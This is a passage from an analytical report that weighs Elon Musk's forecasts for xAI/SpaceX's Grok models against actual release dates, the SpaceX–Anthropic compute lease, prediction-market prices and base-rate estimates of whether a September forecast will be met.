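| October and November | $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |

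The first total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The second comes from IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The third comes from 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) and is based on agreements the companies signed and amended between May and October. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that $120.5 billion is a ceiling and that the companies can reduce or cancel the deal under certain conditions. The notice dates come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), a newsletter that compared the two companies' filings.

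The number of chips may have grown as well. At $1.25 billion a month, 325,000 chips cost about $5.30 each per hour. At $3.1 billion a month, they would cost about $13 each per hour, which seems high for such a large contract. So the 325,000 figure is probably from an earlier stage of the lease, and Anthropic may have access to considerably more chips by the end of 2026.

#### Reasons to suspect the lease

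Anthropic expected to receive all of its capacity by December 2026, so SpaceX was handing over more computing power while trying to finish Grok 4.8.

Anthropic got newer equipment too, not just old equipment that SpaceX no longer wanted. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, said the company would expand its use of GB200 chips in Colossus II during June, Techopedia reported. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that makes up most of Colossus II's second phase.

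SpaceX has to divide the remaining chips among its own models. In April, Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. SpaceX also needs chips to serve a model, so a shortage could delay a public launch even after training had finished. A shortage could explain the decision to start with a small group of Grok Bot users, but a need for more testing could explain it equally well.

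#### Reasons to doubt it

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX describes the lease as a way to earn money from unused capacity. The passage that Willison (2026) quotes says SpaceX can support its own AI, including training Grok 5 at Colossus II, while selling "select compute capacity" to others. SpaceX has an incentive to present the lease this way to investors, so the description is only modest evidence.

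SpaceX's later decisions are better evidence of whether a chip shortage delayed Grok 4.8. In May, Musk described the Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Under the terms in the June prospectus, SpaceX could have given notice in about August and had its chips back by early November. Instead it enlarged the lease and agreed to new terms that moved the first possible notice to January. If a lack of chips had been holding up Grok 4.8, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to take chips back. But it may have decided that $3.1 billion a month was worth delaying Grok.

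A rough calculation also suggests that SpaceX had enough chips for pretraining. The number of arithmetic operations needed to pretrain a model is about

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Suppose Grok 4.8 uses a tenth of its 2.5 trillion and learned from 50 trillion tokens. It then needed 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a Blackwell chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips could finish in about nine days. If the model used all of its parameters for every token, they would need 87 days.

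SpaceX should have had more than 100,000 chips left for its own use after leasing out 325,000. IT之家 reported that the company aimed to have over a million at Colossus II by the end of 2026, so it could have fallen well short and still had chips left after the leases. The assumptions about Grok 4.8 are guesses, and they leave out failed runs and experiments, which can use a large share of a developer's computing power. But under those assumptions, SpaceX could plausibly train a model of this size while renting out hundreds of thousands of chips.

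There is no direct evidence that the lease slowed Grok 4.8, although it must have reduced the computing power that SpaceX could use for experiments. Musk did not mention a chip shortage when he explained the delay, and more chips would not remove the causes he named, because faulty software would still need debugging and a long reinforcement learning attempt would still take hours. The reported contents of the two companies' filings include no statement that the lease delayed a Grok model.

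The new capacity SpaceX plans for 2027 will come too late to help with the September forecast, and SpaceX cannot quickly take back the leased chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's 2 November filing that notice given in January would end the first agreement by early April 2027, shortly after the date by which Musk hoped to lead the field.

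## How have Musk's other dates for Grok held up, and when is Grok 5 due?

Most of Musk's dates for Grok have been too early. In 2026, SpaceX released the numbered updates days or weeks late. As of 6 December 2026, SpaceX had still not released Grok 5, which Musk first promised for the end of 2025. His latest remarks suggest a release in early 2027, after the 24 December deadline for the September forecast.

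### Dates for the Grok 4 models

The table uses the latest reasonable reading of each vague date, so "August" means 31 August and "a few weeks" means four weeks. A plus sign marks a delay that had not ended by 6 December.

| Forecast made | What Musk promised | Date given | What happened | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | A new coding model | August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 came out on 28 August | 0 |
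| April 2026 | Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion parameters | Early May | SpaceX released Grok 4.5 next instead | – |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Three weeks after Grok 4.4, so by 31 May | Released 8 July | 38 |
| June 2026 | A model with 1.5 trillion parameters | July | Grok 4.5, 8 July | 0 |
| June 2026 | A model with 2 trillion parameters | August | Grok 4.7, 21 September | 21 |
| 28 June 2026 | A model trained from scratch every month until the end of the year | Monthly | New base models in July and September only | – |
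| By 8 July 2026 | Public release of Grok 4.5 | 9 July | Released 8 July | 0 |
| By 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | About 7 August | Released 12 August | 5 |
| By 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.7 | "A few weeks later", so by 4 September | Released 21 September | 17 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 3 to 10 September | Released 21 September | 11 |
| Early September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | About 12 September | Released 21 September | 9 |
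| 10 November 2026 | Grok 4.8, after a limited rollout and polishing | By 29 November | Still in beta testing | 7+ |

The promise of a coding model comes from Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Musk's team also promised a multimodal agent for September 2025, but that promise is too vague to score. The technology site BestHub reported the April dates, and *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) quoted the July post about Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The table leaves out Musk's September statement that Grok 4.8 was about to start reinforcement learning, because the actual start date is unknown.

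Musk deserves only modest credit for the two July dates that SpaceX met. Both were for Grok 4.5, which he had planned for May, and one came just before the launch, when PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the public would get the model on 9 July. His forecast for Grok 4.6 was better. About ten days ahead, he gave the date as "around August 7", and he was off by five days, which "around" arguably allows for.

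Musk postponed Grok 4.7 twice, and both new dates were still too early. In that case, SpaceX had a specific fault to fix, a penalty on long answers that made the model stop too soon.

The most ambitious of these forecasts was for monthly releases. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk said on 28 June that SpaceX would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. SpaceX did so in two of the next five months. Grok 4.6, released in August, doesn't count because it reused Grok 4.5's base model. New models in October, November and December would have given SpaceX three chances to reach the level of GPT-6 or Fable by Musk's deadline, but it had released none of them by 6 December.

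### Forecasts of quality

Musk has also predicted how good the models would be, and a model can arrive on time and still disappoint.

| Forecast made | What Musk predicted | Result by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 will be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin | No release to test |
| March 2026 | xAI will catch up with its rivals in 2026 | Open until 31 December |
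| April 2026 | "Grok 5 is AGI" | No release to test |
| 28 June 2026 | Grok 4.5 is close to Claude Opus and perhaps better | Close, but behind Opus 4.8 on most measures |
| By 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.7 will be better than Grok 4.6 in every way except serving speed | Better on all seven launch tests, but used about twice as many output tokens |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 will "exceed all current models" | Wrong |
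| 14 September 2026 | Grok 4.9 might equal Astra or Fable | No release to test |

Musk made the March prediction in reply to a user who said xAI was seven months behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?* (2026) dates the exchange to 14 March, the day after Musk admitted that xAI needed rebuilding. The prediction looked good in August, when Grok 4.6 came within a point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but much worse by December, when Grok 4.7 was far behind the leading models on long computing tasks.

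Musk's June forecast for Grok 4.5, which he made after seeing early test results, was fairly accurate. His August forecast for Grok 4.7 was far too high, and by mid-September, a week before the launch, he had lowered it to roughly the level of Opus 5.0. This suggests that he judges a nearly finished model better than one still in training, though two cases are limited evidence. His September forecast about a model that SpaceX had not finished is therefore more like the August forecast than the June one.

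### Grok 5

Musk first gave a release date for Grok 5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out. *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that Musk expected it before the end of that year and called it "crushingly good". In September, he said training would start within a few weeks, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk reiterates shocking xAI detail, and hints at an upcoming monster*.

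On 14 November 2025, Musk told a Baron Capital investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. He said it would work with text, images, video and audio, follow live video and make its own software tools. 新智元 reports that he put its chance of reaching AGI at about 10%. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* said the model was already in training, with release planned for early 2026.

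| Forecast made | Date for Grok 5 | Time allowed | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 8 August 2025 | End of 2025 | 145 days | 340 days late |
| 14 November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 137 days | 250 days late |
| Date unclear | Second quarter of 2026 | – | 159 days late |
| 4 August 2026 | End of 2026 | 149 days | 25 days left |
| 10 November 2026 | 10 January to 10 February 2027, to pass Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 to 92 days | 35 to 66 days left |

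The second-quarter date is less certain than the others because it comes from *Grok's Roadmap*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. The deadlines Musk set in August 2025, November 2025 and August 2026 were each between four and five months away when he announced them, so the expected wait was about the same after a year.

#### The change of plan in 2026

On 8 April 2026, Musk said that SpaceX was training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters in its Colossus II data centre. He did not say which of them would become Grok 5. According to the software company MindStudio, he estimated that pretraining the larger one would take about two months.

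That estimate was realistic. Under the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4.8, 100,000 chips could pretrain a 10-trillion-parameter model on about 86 trillion tokens in 60 days, which is a plausible amount of data for a model of that size.

A two-month pretraining run under way on 8 April should have ended by about 8 June. Grok 5 had still not been released six months later, so the length of one run cannot explain the delay. SpaceX may have repeated the run, spent longer on later training stages or chosen a different base model.

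On 4 August, Musk told investors about a new plan to train Grok 5 on everything SpaceX had produced in about 25 years, which he hoped would make it the world's best AI engineer. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) suggests that this could include test results, failure investigations and manufacturing records. Such documents would show a model how engineers find and correct mistakes, which public textbooks rarely do in detail. Grok 4.7 already beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering, and more engineering data may well extend that lead. It would help less with office work or medical questions.

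The new data may also have caused a delay. SpaceX could add it in a supplementary stage, as it did with Cursor's data for Grok 4.5, or restart pretraining. Musk has not said which SpaceX chose.

#### What SpaceX has not disclosed

新智元 noted on 7 December, Beijing time, that SpaceX had still not published Grok 5's final number of parameters, the number it uses per token or the computing power used to train it. In August, Anna listed other missing details: the model's architecture, context length, benchmark scores, price, available versions and exact release date.

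Even if the figure of 6 trillion parameters were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of how good the model is. Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, while Grok 4, which is more than a year older, has 3 trillion. 新智元 also gives the example of GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai that runs some of its layers repeatedly and reportedly performs like models three or four times its size. The trade magazine R&D World suggested that Grok 5 might mark the high point of "naïve scaling", or improving models mainly by making them bigger.

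#### When is Grok 5 due?

The last release date Musk explicitly gave for Grok 5 was the end of 2026. On 10 November he said it should surpass Opus 5.5 perhaps in two or three months, which would be between 10 January and 10 February 2027. Both could be true if SpaceX releases Grok 5 in December and then improves it. But Grok 4.8 was still in beta on 6 December, so a Grok 5 release in early 2027 seems more likely.

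Musk's January-to-February range runs from 17 to 48 days after the September forecast's deadline. To meet that forecast, Grok 5 would have to arrive before the range begins, and Musk has never been early with Grok 5. Even if Grok passes Opus 5.5 in February, it might not be ahead of Anthropic. 新智元 reported that in early December people were already sharing work that supposedly came from Opus 5.6, though nobody had confirmed its origin.

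### Prediction markets and outside forecasters

People on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 87 cents implies a probability of about 87%.

ClearMarket's page *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?*, which tracks these markets, listed Kalshi's prices on 3 June 2026. Kalshi settles the contracts based on reports from several news sources.

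| Grok 5 released before | Price on 3 June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 14% | Not released |
| 1 October 2026 | 83% | Not released |
| 1 January 2027 | 87% | Open on 6 December |

The traders were right to doubt a release in June but badly wrong about the summer. Their prices put a 69% chance on the third quarter and only 4% on the fourth. Once September had passed without a release, the same prices implied a chance of

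(87 − 83) / (100 − 83) ≈ 24%

that Grok 5 would come out by the end of the year. That figure uses only what traders knew in June. The delay to Grok 4.8 and Musk's November remark should lower it further. The market was also thin, with a few thousand dollars of trading listed for each contract, so one enthusiastic buyer could have moved the price.

In mid-May, traders on Polymarket gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of release by 30 June. The market, *Grok 5 released by...?*, required public access, so an open beta or open waiting list would count but a closed beta would not. The private testing of Grok 4.8 in November would not have counted as a release under that rule.

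Traders also bet on which company would have the best model at the end of October 2026. On Polymarket, they gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23% and Meta 3.5%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). If the prices added up to 100%, SpaceX, OpenAI and everyone else shared the remaining 3.5%. OpenAI was below 1%, about a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. That price makes sense only if the contract depended on a ranking that did not favour Astra, so it is weak evidence of general ability.

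A Kalshi contract pays out on the company with the highest coding average on the benchmark site LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, ignoring later corrections. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in late August that Anthropic's contract was trading near 60 cents. But a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had ever led the ranking, so Grok would have to reach first place for the first time. The September forecast sets a much easier test, since Grok only has to match one of two older models.

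The forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked where xAI's best model would rank among each organisation's best models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on 17 October 2025. The 45 participants' final forecast gave a 95% chance that it would be fifth or lower, and it was. They could watch the leaderboard until the question closed, so their final forecast was easier than one made months ahead.

### How much should the record count against the September forecast?

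The table below compares how long Musk said people would wait with how long they actually waited. It covers only the late releases for which the starting date is known or can be estimated.

| Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, from April | 43 days | 81 days | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.6, from July | 10 days | 15 days | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7, from July | 38 days | 55 days | 1.4 |
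| Grok 4.7, from mid-August | 28 days | 39 days | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7, from early September | 10 days | 19 days | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.8, from November | 19 days | 26+ days | 1.4+ |
| Grok 5, from August 2025 | 145 days | 485+ days | 3.3+ |
| Grok 5, from November 2025 | 137 days | 387+ days | 2.8+ |

The September forecast allowed at most 91 days. If SpaceX overran by the same proportion as with Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, it would reach the level of GPT-6 or Fable between late January and mid-March 2027. If it overran as badly as with Grok 5, it would take until at least June.

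Musk's record also gives a rough probability that a model will meet its deadline. Several of his forecasts concern the same model, so it is fairer to count each model once, using the first specific date he gave for it. That leaves seven models: the 2025 coding model and Grok 4.4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Only the coding model met its date, though Grok 4.6 came close.

The rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases. The estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of successes and *n* is the number of cases. The rule treats every probability as equally likely before the first case.

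| Successes | Estimated chance of meeting a date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 (Grok 4.6 counts as late) | 22% | 5% to 47% |
| 2 of 7 (Grok 4.6 counts as on time) | 33% | 11% to 60% |

"Cautiously optimistic" suggests a chance somewhat above 50%. Based on the record alone, a reader should have lowered that to between a fifth and a third. The ranges are wide enough to fit anyone from a very poor forecaster to one who is right about half the time, and reclassifying one case changes the estimate by 11 percentage points.

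The seven cases are not independent either, because one problem with software or data can delay several models in a row. Musk also set the first dates for Grok 5 before he rebuilt the AI unit and bought Cursor, and SpaceX's releases in the summer of 2026 were much closer to schedule. His missed predictions outside AI show a habit of optimism, but they are almost no evidence of how long it takes to train a language model. Forbes Italia recalls that he repeatedly promised fully driverless Teslas in the 2010s and said in 2011 that he could put a person on Mars within a decade.

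The September forecast also differs from the seven cases because Musk spoke of having a model, not releasing one, so he could be right even if SpaceX launched it late. But the model has to be as good as GPT-6 or Fable by the forecast date, which makes the forecast harder to meet than one that requires only a release.
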